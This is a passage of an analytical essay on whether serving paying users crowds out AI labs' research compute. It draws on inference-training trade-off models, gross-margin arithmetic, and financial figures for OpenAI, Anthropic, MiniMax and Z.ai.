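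Villalobos and Atkinson give an example with more realistic numbers. If 300 million people each send a model one 1,000-token query a day, the model processes about 110 trillion tokens a year. Training a model of GPT-3's size by the Chinchilla rule takes 3.5 trillion tokens, which require as much compute as about 10 trillion tokens of inference. Inference would then take about ten times as much compute as training, and the developer would probably save compute overall by overtraining a smaller model.

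Sardana and colleagues estimate that this starts to matter at around a billion requests. They trained 47 models and found that quality kept improving up to 10,000 training tokens per parameter, 500 times the Chinchilla ratio, but that formulas fitted to ordinary ratios overestimate how much the extra tokens help at such extremes. Labs can therefore go far beyond ordinary ratios in training smaller models on more data to save compute on serving, though the benefit will be smaller than a simple projection would suggest.

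A lab that can't get more compute has a different problem, since it can't go from 20 zettaFLOP to 40. In its essay on training once and deploying many copies, Epoch AI provides a formula that covers this case. Running twice as many copies of a model produces twice the output, so output is proportional to I. If a lab can also replace one order of magnitude of training with c orders of magnitude of inference, output must be proportional to:

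I × T^c

Here c equals α ÷ β. For a fixed total of T + I, output is highest when training gets c ÷ (1 + c) of the compute, which is the α ÷ (α + β) of the earlier rule. The number of customers doesn't appear in the formula, so even a lab with far more demand than it can meet gets the most useful work from its chips at the same split. Using more of them to serve customers would leave it with a worse model and less output overall. This applies only to a lab planning ahead, because a lab that runs short of chips this week already has its model and can increase output only by running more copies.

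The same formula implies increasing returns to compute. Epoch AI illustrates this with c = 1 and a model that uses 10²⁶ operations for training and 10²⁶ for inference. Doubling either one doubles the output, so doubling both quadruples the output with only twice the total compute. Human workers don't offer the same returns, because a company has to train each person separately. A growing lab therefore has a reason to divide new chips between training and inference. Epoch AI sets price effects aside, but the additional output makes the lab money only if customers want it at something like current prices.

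### Limits of the trade-off

Epoch AI thinks the most likely flaw in its argument is that labs will run out of ways to reduce inference compute through extra training. Villalobos and Atkinson expected extra training to cut inference compute per answer by at least one order of magnitude. Combining methods might save two or three, but methods that work in the same way interfere with each other. Overtraining and pruning, for instance, both make the model smaller. Epoch AI estimates that the number of tokens processed worldwide is growing about tenfold a year. Under the square-root rule, labs should cut compute per answer by half an order of magnitude for each tenfold rise in use. At that pace, one order of magnitude would last only two years, and labs have already used up some of it.

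Better methods and cheaper hardware cut the cost of a given capability by a factor of perhaps five to ten a year, according to Epoch AI. The part that comes from better methods eases the pressure that inference puts on training. But models below a certain size probably can't do general agentic work, however labs train them, and heavily distilled models seem more brittle. If labs reached that limit while use kept growing, inference would grow in step with use and training's share of compute would fall. Training compute wouldn't shrink, but labs would have no reason to add to it to make serving cheaper.

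There is also a limit to how far extra inference can replace training, which protects training compute. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens in every period studied, and that models with more training scored higher at any token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger of two OpenAI models gained about five times as much from each extra token as the smaller one. A lab therefore can't replace the next round of training by having the old model generate more tokens, at least on hard problems.

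Labs also have to decide how much to train a model before they know how much people will use it. Suppose the lab in the earlier example trains with 10 zettaFLOP, expecting to use 10 for inference, and usage is four times what it expected. It uses 50 in total, only 25% more than the 40 it would have used with perfect foresight, but training gets a fifth of the compute instead of half. A surge in demand can therefore move a lab far from an even split until it trains its next model. Pope pointed out that a lab can also overestimate usage, because a model may turn out worse than its rivals and find few users, so the lab should count only part of the usage it hopes for. If half of its models fail in this way, the square-root rule implies about 30% less training.

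If chips do a third as many operations per hour in serving as in training, because they spend more time waiting for memory, a lab that divides its chip-hours evenly uses only a quarter of its operations for inference. Falling compute prices have the opposite effect, because serving comes after training. If the price has halved by then, equal spending buys twice as many operations for inference as for training. Neither effect changes the best division of spending, because the rule applies to whatever the lab is trying to minimize.

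Long contexts are a bigger problem for the argument, because they may reduce the inference compute a lab saves by overtraining a smaller model. In Epoch AI's model of a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese open model, the rack reads 500 gigabytes of parameters at each step of generating text, and that one read serves all its users. The rack also reads a stored record of each user's context, which is about 0.28 gigabytes at 8,500 tokens. At that length, it takes about 1,800 simultaneous users for the records to exceed the parameters in size. With contexts of 128,000 tokens, it takes about 120. Overtraining a smaller model then saves less than the rule assumes, unless the lab also shrinks the records. As agents with long contexts do more of the work, the best share of compute for inference would rise.

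The rule also minimizes the cost of reaching a given quality, while frontier labs compete to offer the best model. A lab may train well beyond the lowest-cost point because the best model attracts customers, and it can then sell that model at several levels of reasoning effort. In that case, training would take more compute than the rule suggests.

Even if every model used as much compute for serving as for training over its life, a lab might not split its annual compute evenly between the two. Suppose a lab trains each model in one half-year and serves it in the next, and its compute doubles every six months, as You estimates Anthropic's does. At any time the lab is serving one model and training another that needs twice as much compute, so training gets two thirds of the total. If the lab stopped growing, training's share would fall to half. A fall in training's share could therefore result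 from slower growth, even if serving customers had taken no compute away from training.

Experiments are the largest gap between the theory and real labs. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs take about 10% to 23% of R&D compute spending. Serving would get between 9% and 18% of a lab's compute if it matched only the final run, and half if it matched all of R&D. Anthropic's share for serving in the first half of 2026, a little under a third, falls between the two. There is a case for counting the experiments, since some of them lead to models that are cheaper to run, and a lab with more customers gains more from each such discovery. But the measured exchange rates come from changing how developers train or run particular models. They don't show how much inference a lab saves by doing ten times as many experiments, and the rule can't give a best share for R&D as a whole without that number.

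## The case that paying users enlarge the training budget

A lab's customers use its chips, but they also pay for them. If they pay more than it costs to serve them, the lab can spend the surplus on R&D compute. Fast-growing revenue also attracts investors and lenders, who can supply far more money than the surplus. Competition then pushes the lab to spend this money on better models instead of keeping it as profit. On this view, the lab ends up with more R&D compute than it would have had with fewer customers, even if R&D's share of its total compute falls.

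In Amodei's example of a squeeze, unexpected demand took $20 billion from training but added $60 billion to profit. If the lab can spend that profit on chips the following year, its research will have more compute over the two years than it would have had without the extra demand.

### What a dollar of serving pays for

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing a product. For a lab, that cost is mostly inference compute, so a lab that earns $100 and spends $60 on serving has a gross margin of 40%. If m is the margin, each dollar of serving brings in 1 ÷ (1 − m) dollars of revenue. Subtracting the dollar itself leaves:

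surplus per dollar of serving = m ÷ (1 − m)

At a margin of 40%, a dollar of serving brings in $1.67 and leaves $0.67 that could go to R&D compute. The surplus rises steeply with the margin:

| Gross margin | Revenue per dollar of serving | Surplus per dollar of serving |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $1.43 | $0.43 |
| 50% | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| 67% | $3.00 | $2.00 |
| 85% | $6.67 | $5.67 |

If a lab spends its whole surplus on R&D compute, R&D's share of its compute spending equals its gross margin. A lab with a 30% margin can't put more than 30% of its compute spending into R&D unless it has another source of money. The limit is lower in practice, because the surplus also has to cover salaries, marketing and offices. If those take 20% of revenue, a lab with a 40% margin has $0.33 left for R&D compute for each dollar it spends on serving.

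If the margin and the other costs' share of revenue stay the same, the R&D funded by customers' payments grows as fast as serving, so twice as many customers would pay for twice as much research. This funding would fall only if the surplus on each dollar of serving shrank faster than serving grew.

### GPT-5's four months

Altman and Amodei have both suggested that each model earns enough to cover its own development, and that labs lose money only because they are already paying for the next, larger one. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho tested this on OpenAI's GPT-5 in *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Epoch AI, January 2026, revised March 2026). Only company-wide figures were available, so they counted all of OpenAI's sales, including those from older models, between the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and that of GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

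They estimate revenue for the period at about $6 billion, since OpenAI's monthly revenue passed $1 billion in July and reached about $1.7 billion by the end of the year. They estimate that inference, including for free users, cost about $4 billion, based on reports of OpenAI's margin for the whole year and the assumption that inference costs rose in line with revenue. The result is a gross margin of about 30%, with a plausible range of 25% to 45%.

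Other costs used up nearly all of the remaining $2 billion. The study puts non-R&D staff at $1 billion, marketing at $0.5 billion, and legal and office costs at $0.2 billion. OpenAI also owed Microsoft about 20% of its revenue under an earlier deal, which probably pushed it into a loss before any research spending.

It is hard to isolate how much of OpenAI's research went into GPT-5, so Sevilla and colleagues counted only R&D spending in the four months between the release of o3, an earlier reasoning model, and the release of GPT-5. OpenAI spent around $5 billion on R&D in that period. Even before subtracting other operating costs, GPT-5's gross profit of $2 billion covered only 40% of that. At the same rate, GPT-5 would have needed ten months as OpenAI's main model to cover the full amount, but it was the main model for only four. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three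 months.

Four months of R&D is a low estimate for GPT-5, because the model also drew on the research behind o1 and o3. Attributing all of that work to GPT-5 may still overstate its share, since later models will use some of it too. Annual figures avoid the problem of dividing R&D between models. In 2025, OpenAI had about $13.1 billion of revenue and spent about $8.8 billion on inference. That left $4.3 billion towards R&D spending of about $15 billion, so OpenAI depended on investors for most of its research. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites press reports of OpenAI's audited accounts that put its total costs for the year at $34 billion, of which revenue covered 38%.

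Sevilla and colleagues don't conclude that GPT-5 was a bad investment. A model that loses money can still attract customers and help a lab raise money for the next one, which may earn much more. In that case, customers support research mainly by making investors more willing to pay for it.

### Anthropic's revenue and compute bill

Anthropic's share-sale filing is more detailed, with revenue and compute costs for each quarter. Parekh calculates that the company spent about $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, and $0.48 in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic added the third quarter in an amendment on 2 November, and the figure for that quarter rose to $0.58, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026).

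| Quarter | Revenue (billions) | Compute and infrastructure (billions) | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.4 | $0.9 | $2.51 |
| Q2 2025 | $0.8 | $1.4 | $1.77 |
| Q3 2025 | $1.4 | $2.0 | $1.48 |
| Q4 2025 | about $2.1 | about $3.0 | about $1.50 |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7 | $3.4 | $0.72 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 | $5.6 | $0.48 |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0 | $9.9 | $0.58 |

Several of these figures come directly from reports on the filing. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives revenue for three of the quarters. *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the compute bill for the latest quarter, and *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the total for the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives the ratio for the end of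 2025. The other figures are derived from these by subtraction or from published growth rates.

A lab's compute bill includes both serving and R&D, so once the bill is smaller than revenue, customers are paying for all of the lab's R&D compute as well as their own use. Anthropic passed that point in the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter, customers covered its other operating costs too, and it made an operating profit of $974 million. In the third quarter, it had an operating loss of $567 million after a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without that charge, it would have made about $1.4 billion. These results are the best evidence for the funding argument, because customers were paying for research that investors had previously funded.

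The ratio of compute spending to revenue doesn't show how much of the spending went to research. A lab that spends $0.40 per dollar of revenue on serving and $0.08 on research has the same ratio as one that spends $0.10 on serving and $0.38 on research. The displacement argument predicts that labs will move chips from research to serving customers, which would also lower the ratio. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the first quarter of 2026 while its compute bill rose by only about an eighth, so the table alone can't rule out such a shift.

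Anthropic's R&D compute spending almost certainly rose in the first half of 2026, even as its total compute spending became much smaller relative to revenue. Kahn puts the cost of serving the company's customers at $2.4 billion for that period, which leaves about $6.5 billion spent on compute for other purposes, mostly R&D. Anthropic's entire compute bill for the previous six months was only about $5 billion.

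The same figure implies a gross margin of about 85%, or almost $6 of surplus for every dollar spent on serving. Sevilla and colleagues note that Anthropic had projected a margin of about 40% in December 2025. The two margins may not include the same costs, but much of the improvement is probably real.

The table doesn't show that customers' money made compute grow faster. Anthropic's compute bill roughly tripled between the first and last quarters of 2025, when investors were covering the shortfall, and roughly tripled again over the next three quarters, when customers were covering the bill. But the second tripling added about $7 billion a quarter, compared with about $2 billion for the first. Investors might have paid that too, but they would have had to accept far larger losses.

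### Money from investors

Even at Anthropic, investors have supplied far more cash than customers. Parekh reports that the company's operations brought in $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, while financing brought in $110.8 billion. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, describes a plan to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. A day later, Anthropic (2026) announced that it was selling 956 million at $83. That comes to about $79 billion before fees, a third more than the middle of the planned range and enough to pay for two years of compute at the third-quarter rate. Existing shareholders also sold some shares, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts the total at a record $81.3 billion.

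This money supports the funding argument only to the extent that investors provided it because the lab had paying customers. Investors who wanted a share in a fast-growing business invested because of those customers, but those betting that the lab will build AGI might have invested almost as much if it had few customers.

Investors seem to watch revenue closely. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47% in the third quarter. Around the same time, according to Parekh, some investors began discussing a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion, down from $2 trillion. A fall in technology shares probably also contributed to the lower valuation.

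Lenders have been more cautious than shareholders. Dina reports that three banks and the investment firm Blackstone will fund a company to buy chips from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic from 2027. Broadcom has agreed to cover losses on the $63 billion deal if Anthropic defaults, which suggests the lenders weren't willing to rely on Anthropic's future revenue alone.

This funding is fragile because it depends on growth. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute, while much of its revenue is not secured by long-term contracts. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) says demand for the company's products may be nearing saturation. If so, the surplus would stop growing just as investors became less willing to add to it.

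Shareholders may also prefer profit to spending on training. Forrester expects Anthropic to prioritize lower running costs over greater capability in its coding agent, Claude Code, in the near term. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against its public mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. This duty gives the board grounds to refuse a demand for quick profits, but doesn't oblige it to spend the money on training.

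Shareholders' interests protect research more reliably when a lab is growing fast. A valuation of $1.5 trillion is about 22 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors wouldn't pay that for a company whose models were about to fall behind, so shareholders who forced Anthropic to cut research could lose more on their shares than they gained in profit. The risk of such cuts would be greater at a lab that had stopped growing, because investors might see further training as a waste of money.

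### Free users and falling prices

Free users take compute without adding to the surplus. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on serving paying users in 2025 and around $4 billion on serving free users, according to press reports that Sevilla and colleagues cite. If it had served only paying users, its gross margin would have been about 66%, twice what it was. Serving free users therefore used up about half of the money OpenAI could otherwise have spent on research.

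The displacement argument is strongest for growth in free use, at least in the short run. But free service is also OpenAI's main form of advertising, and some free users later pay. OpenAI has also started showing advertisements to some users, which Sevilla and colleagues estimate could bring in $2 billion to $15 billion a year. That would cover between half and almost four times the cost of serving free users in 2025. A lab short of chips can also restrict free use first, with little immediate loss of revenue.

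Price competition could shrink the surplus even if every user paid. If use and serving costs stay the same, a 10% price cut removes a third of the surplus at a 30% margin, but only about an eighth at an 85% margin. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter, only about 3% of what it would otherwise have earned. Larger cuts may follow, because Anthropic's margins are now public and Parekh expects OpenAI to set its prices accordingly.

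Price cuts need not hurt research if serving costs fall just as fast or if lower prices bring in enough new use. If competition pushed prices down to the cost of serving, customers would contribute nothing to R&D, however many there were. Labs would then depend on investors or, in Google's case, on profits from other businesses. Sevilla and colleagues think healthy margins could survive, because customers have few alternatives when only a handful of companies compete. The funding argument therefore works best when labs compete mainly on the quality of their models, because that competition forces them to spend on research without taking away the money to do it.

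### When money can't buy more chips

A surplus helps researchers only once the lab can turn it into compute. If the lab can't get more chips this year, it still has to choose between customers and research, however much customers pay. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* describes the same choice at the largest cloud companies. Microsoft could have sold more cloud computing to customers, but it prioritized its own products because they had higher margins and more long-term value.

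In the third quarter, Anthropic had to buy $5.0 billion of compute, about half its total, under short-term commitments that cost significantly more than its long-term contracts. Nolan reports that this extra cost was largely why Anthropic's operating margin, before stock-based pay and the donation charges, fell from 19% to 15%.

The higher price also means that Anthropic's compute grew by less than its spending. Suppose short-term compute cost twice as much as long-term compute, and Anthropic had bought none of it in the second quarter. The $5.0 billion would then have bought only as much compute as $2.5 billion buys on a long contract. Anthropic's compute bill rose by 78% in the third quarter, but under these assumptions its compute would have risen by only about a third.

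When chip supply is fixed, a lab can also use its revenue to outbid rivals for chips. This can enlarge its R&D but leaves fewer chips for other labs, because all the labs together can't buy more than suppliers have made.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and finds that a shortage of money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute, even though frontier labs' plans cost far more than their profits. If money isn't the main constraint, extra revenue adds little to a lab's R&D compute this year, which weakens the funding argument. But money may be plentiful because customers have made the labs look like good investments, in which case losing those customers would soon make it scarce.

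## How labs have divided their compute so far

If serving users were displacing research, R&D's share of compute should have fallen as labs gained customers. It fell at OpenAI between 2024 and 2025 but rose at Anthropic between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold. The evidence covers only four companies and comes from leaked accounts, listing documents and analysts' estimates based on them.

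In the table below, the ratio is R&D compute divided by serving compute, with both measured in money.

| Lab | Period | R&D compute | Serving compute | Ratio | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | about $1.8 billion | 2.8 | Estimate by Epoch AI from press reports of investor documents |
| OpenAI | 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 1 | Reported figures as Epoch AI reads them |
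| Anthropic | 2025 | about $4.1 billion | about $2.7 billion | 1.5 | Estimate by Epoch AI from press reports of company projections |
| Anthropic | January to June 2026 | up to $6.5 billion | about $2.4 billion | up to 2.7 | Listing documents, by subtraction |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 3.7 | Listing documents |
| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 20 | Listing documents |

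Epoch AI says only that OpenAI's split in 2025 was roughly even. It also says that the $50 billion OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026 is about three times the 2025 budget, which implies a 2025 total of about $17 billion.

### OpenAI in 2024

In September 2024, OpenAI gave investors documents that The Information and The New York Times later saw. According to their reports, the company was spending $3 billion on training compute that year and $1.8 billion on inference. It also listed $1 billion of research compute "amortized" over several years, meaning that the $1 billion was one year's share of a larger cost. Epoch AI assumed that the cost was spread over two years, which would mean OpenAI used $2 billion of research compute in 2024, and added this to the training figure.

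The assumption about how many years OpenAI spread the cost over makes little difference. R&D's share of compute spending is 74% if OpenAI spread the cost over two years, 77% if it used three years, and 69% if it didn't spread the cost at all.

A bigger worry is that the documents relied on projections for the last quarter. The journalist Ed Zitron obtained OpenAI's accounts for 2024 and 2025, which can be used to check the documents' figures. The technology site TechSpot reports that the accounts show a 2024 cost of revenue (the direct cost of providing the product) of $2.65 billion, $0.85 billion more than the inference figure. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's sales probably explains most of the gap, since 20% of that year's $3.7 billion revenue would be $0.74 billion.

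The $1.8 billion presumably excludes what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models for its own products, such as Copilot. It is right to exclude that spending here, because OpenAI could not have given those chips to its researchers. The figure may also exclude the cost of serving free users, if OpenAI counted it as marketing. But sales and marketing came to only $1.11 billion in 2024, and even if all of that had gone to compute for free users, R&D would still have had 63% of compute spending.

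### OpenAI's 2025 accounts

The accounts for 2025 seem to contradict an even split, but they don't measure compute directly. TechSpot reports R&D expenses of $19.18 billion and a cost of revenue of $7.5 billion. If both were entirely compute, R&D would have had 72% of the total. However, R&D expenses include much besides compute, and the cost of revenue leaves out much of the cost of serving users.

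Of the R&D expenses, $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, presumably almost all for compute. The other $8.6 billion had to cover researchers' salaries, stock awards and any R&D compute that OpenAI rented from other suppliers. Stock awards count as an expense even though the company pays no cash for them. They may explain much of the difference between the $19 billion in the accounts and the $15 billion that Sevilla and colleagues give for OpenAI's R&D spending that year.

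OpenAI's $7.5 billion cost of revenue is too small to include the cost of serving all its users. Sevilla and colleagues cite press figures of about $4.5 billion for serving paying users and $4 billion for free ones, or $8.5 billion in total. The $7.5 billion probably also includes Microsoft's share of revenue, about $2.6 billion at 20%. Without that share, $4.9 billion remains, which is close to the reported cost of serving paying users alone.

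OpenAI therefore probably recorded the cost of free users somewhere else, most likely under sales and marketing. That expense rose from $1.11 billion in 2024 to $5.73 billion in 2025. Subtracting $4 billion for free users leaves $1.7 billion, in line with Sevilla and colleagues' estimate that OpenAI spent $0.5 billion on marketing in four months, a rate of $1.5 billion a year. This breakdown is inferred from totals, and other breakdowns could produce the same totals.

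R&D's share depends heavily on which figures one compares:

| Counted as R&D compute | Counted as serving compute | R&D share |
|---|---|---|
| All R&D expenses ($19.2 billion) | Cost of revenue ($7.5 billion) | 72% |
| R&D payments to Microsoft ($10.6 billion) | Cost of revenue ($7.5 billion) | 59% |
| R&D payments to Microsoft ($10.6 billion) | Paying and free users ($8.8 billion) | 55% |

The last row uses Sevilla and colleagues' estimate of all inference spending in 2025 and comes close to Epoch AI's even split. But its two amounts add up to $19.4 billion rather than $17 billion. Perhaps "roughly triple" was imprecise, or some of the money paid to Microsoft bought something other than compute. There could also be an error in the other direction, because OpenAI rents chips from Oracle, CoreWeave and others too. If $2.6 billion of its R&D compute came from them, R&D's share would be 60%.

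OpenAI's R&D share therefore probably fell from about 74% in 2024 to between 50% and 60% in 2025. The fall disappears only if three doubtful assumptions all hold: that OpenAI didn't spread its research costs in 2024, that it spent its whole marketing budget that year on free users, and that it rented a lot of R&D compute outside Microsoft in 2025.

### Anthropic before and after its filing

Epoch AI based its estimate for Anthropic in 2025 on an article published that December in The Information. The article reported that Anthropic had spent $4.1 billion on training its models, which Epoch AI took to mean all R&D compute. It also reported a gross margin of 40%, which on projected revenue of $4.5 billion leaves $2.7 billion for inference. Epoch AI calls these estimates "somewhat speculative" because second-hand reports don't make clear what the company included in each category.

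The quarterly compute and infrastructure costs in Anthropic's share-sale filing add up to about $7.3 billion for 2025, fairly close to the estimate of $6.8 billion. R&D's share, originally estimated at 60%, would be 56% if the extra $0.5 billion all went to serving customers and 63% if it all went to R&D.

The filing supports a better figure for the first half of 2026, when Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute. Kahn's figure of $2.4 billion for serving customers is 27% of that total, which fits Downing's estimate of less than a third. The $2.4 billion is 15% of revenue, which agrees with the 85% margin in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*.

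Kahn also reports that the cost of serving customers had risen 135% in a year, so it must have been about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025. Anthropic's whole compute bill for those months was $2.3 billion, according to EconoTimes, so serving took about 44% of it. Subtracting the $1.0 billion from Epoch AI's full-year estimate leaves $1.7 billion for the second half of 2025, or about 34% of that half's compute. The second-half figure combines two sources and is the least reliable of the three, but it is consistent with a steady decline from 44% to 27%.

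Compute for everything except serving grew fivefold over the same twelve months, from $1.3 billion to $6.5 billion. Some of the $6.5 billion may have paid for idle chips rather than R&D, because until recently Anthropic mainly bought computing services from cloud companies and recorded the expense as capacity became available. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, point out that the filing doesn't show how much of its contracted capacity Anthropic uses.

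The $2.4 billion may also exclude the cost of serving free users, which OpenAI seems to record separately. For serving to have reached half of Anthropic's compute, free users would have had to cost another $2.1 billion in six months, nearly as much as paying customers. The ratio is almost as high at OpenAI, but Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, so its free users probably cost far less.

The $2.4 billion could also overstate the cost of serving compute, because it may include the fees Anthropic pays to sell through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Strauss and O'Reilly note that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through these marketplaces, and that Anthropic doesn't disclose what it pays each company.

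The split is harder to estimate for the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's compute bill rose from $5.6 billion in the second quarter to $9.9 billion, and about half of the new total was short-term capacity at high prices. If the margin on serving stayed at 85%, serving customers cost about $2.5 billion, or a quarter of the bill. But if Anthropic bought all $4.3 billion of extra capacity to serve customers, serving rose to about $6.0 billion, or 60% of the bill, and spending on R&D compute did not grow. This second estimate assumes that serving cost about $1.7 billion in the second quarter, which comes from dividing the first-half serving cost between the two quarters in proportion to revenue.

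Total costs are the same in both cases, so Anthropic's profit doesn't show which is closer to the truth. The number of tokens served and the cost per token would show this, and Strauss and O'Reilly want the US Securities and Exchange Commission to make AI companies report both.

Comparisons with later years will be even harder because Anthropic has begun leasing equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases through Broadcom. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that Anthropic accounts for such leases more like investments in equipment and spreads out their cost. Its quarterly compute expense may therefore change with the type of contract, even if the number of chips doesn't.

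### MiniMax and Z.ai

MiniMax and Z.ai went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their listing documents contain the most direct evidence on how any AI company divides its compute. Epoch AI took the figures for both R&D and inference from these documents, so it didn't have to estimate inference costs from a reported margin. R&D accounted for 79% of the compute at MiniMax and 95% at Z.ai.

These high shares mostly reflect how little the companies were selling. MiniMax had revenue of $53 million in the nine months and spent 2.7 times as much on R&D compute. Z.ai had revenue of $27 million in its half-year and spent 6.8 times as much. Investors were paying for nearly all the research, and few customers competed with it for chips. Z.ai's true R&D share may be even higher, because its R&D figure covers only computing services bought from others, not research on its own hardware.

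Spending at this stage can change very quickly, so a ratio from one half-year is a poor guide to the ratio in the next. Denain and Wu put Z.ai's R&D compute at $216 million for the twelve months to June 2025, with $183 million of that in the second six months, which leaves only about $33 million for the first six.

### How much of R&D is final training runs

Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. They took each company's total R&D compute spending from its accounts or from press reports, and estimated the cost of the final runs from the models it released. Because a lab pays for training some months before a release, they matched each period of spending with models that came out about a quarter later.

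For most models, they started from an estimate of the number of operations and converted it into money:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that training achieves. Their calculation uses Nvidia's H800 chip, which has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At 25% utilization, it performs 8.9 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour. A run of 10²⁵ operations, the low end of the range Epoch AI gives for OpenAI's GPT-4o, would take about 11 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $22 million.

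Denain and Wu didn't know the exact utilization or prices, so they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with random values from plausible ranges. For pretraining, most utilization values were between 15% and 35%, and most prices were between $1.50 and $3 an hour. They assumed lower utilization for reinforcement learning because chips are less busy when generating rollouts.

GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of OpenAI's final-run spending in 2024. Epoch AI knew more about the data center than about the number of operations, so it estimated this model's cost differently, multiplying the number of chips by the length of the run and the hourly price. Its ranges were 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The run would have cost $130 million if every value were at its low end and $1.2 billion if every value were at its high end, which is very unlikely. Even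 $1.2 billion is less than a quarter of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute, so the finding that final runs are a minority of R&D spending is much more certain than the exact figure of 9.6%.

MiniMax's figure is less certain because much of it depends on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. If Denain and Wu leave the Hailuo models out of the final runs, the share falls to 12.2%. That is too low, because they couldn't also remove the Hailuo experiments from total R&D.

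Sources also differ on the period that MiniMax's R&D compute figure covers. Denain and Wu give $141 million for the twelve months to September 2025, while Epoch AI's spending breakdown gives $142 million for only the last nine of those months. Both can be right only if MiniMax spent almost nothing on R&D compute in the last quarter of 2024. If the nine-month period is correct, a full year of R&D compute cost more than $141 million, and final runs may have taken 17% to 20% of it instead of 23%.

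Denain and Wu expected companies that trail the frontier to spend relatively more on final training runs, because they can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip many experiments. MiniMax fits that expectation and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to test it.

The OpenAI estimate is also getting old. It assumes that turning a base model into one of the early reasoning models, such as o1, took between 1% and 30% as much compute as training the base model. If labs now use far more reinforcement learning to train the models they release, final runs may take a larger share of R&D compute than they did in 2024.

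The estimates divide OpenAI's $6.8 billion compute bill for that year into about 7% for final training runs, 66% for other R&D and 26% for serving. Inference therefore took almost four times as much compute as training if training means only the final runs, but a little over a third as much if it includes all R&D.

### Industry-wide figures and the missing labs

Activant Capital claims that inference takes two thirds of all AI compute. This doesn't contradict these lower shares at the labs, because such figures cover the whole industry, including companies that do almost no frontier training. They are also often repeated without a traceable source.

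Inference can take up a larger share of compute across the industry than at frontier labs. Suppose those labs used a third of the world's AI compute and devoted 40% of their own to serving models. If everyone else used 80% of their compute for inference, the industry-wide share would be two thirds. That share could also rise while every lab moved compute toward research, as long as other companies' inference grew quickly enough. Epoch AI thinks the top labs may come to use a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years. If they do, industry-wide figures will better reflect how those labs divide their compute.

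If a figure for inference compute also counts reinforcement learning rollouts, a lab that expanded its reinforcement learning would seem to be shifting compute toward inference even if it served no more customers than before.

The most important missing figure is how Google divides its compute. Epoch AI estimates the total compute of five frontier developers but reports a split only for OpenAI. For Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab, even the totals are very uncertain, because outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide chips among their labs, cloud customers and other AI products. Estimating Google's split would also require deciding what counts as serving, because AI answers in its search engine use DeepMind's models, but another part of the company may pay for the chips.

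Better data may come from the labs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measurements for the public to follow. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor such measurements. They could provide information missing from accounts, such as how much of the compute not used for customers sits idle.

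### Share, growth and absolute size

The weakest sense of crowding out is a fall in the share of compute that goes to R&D. That share fell by 14 to 24 percentage points at OpenAI between 2024 and 2025, but rose at Anthropic from about 56% to as much as 73% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Dwarkesh Patel expects labs to shift compute toward R&D, as Anthropic did, as they get closer to AI that improves itself.

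The difference may have more to do with the labs' customers than with their attitudes to research. OpenAI serves around a billion people, most of whom pay nothing, so its serving costs can grow much faster than its income. Anthropic's customers mostly pay by use, and in the first half of 2026 they paid almost seven times what it cost to serve them. The labs' figures also cover different periods. OpenAI's split for 2026 could differ a lot from its split for 2025, and the $50 billion total doesn't show which way it has moved.

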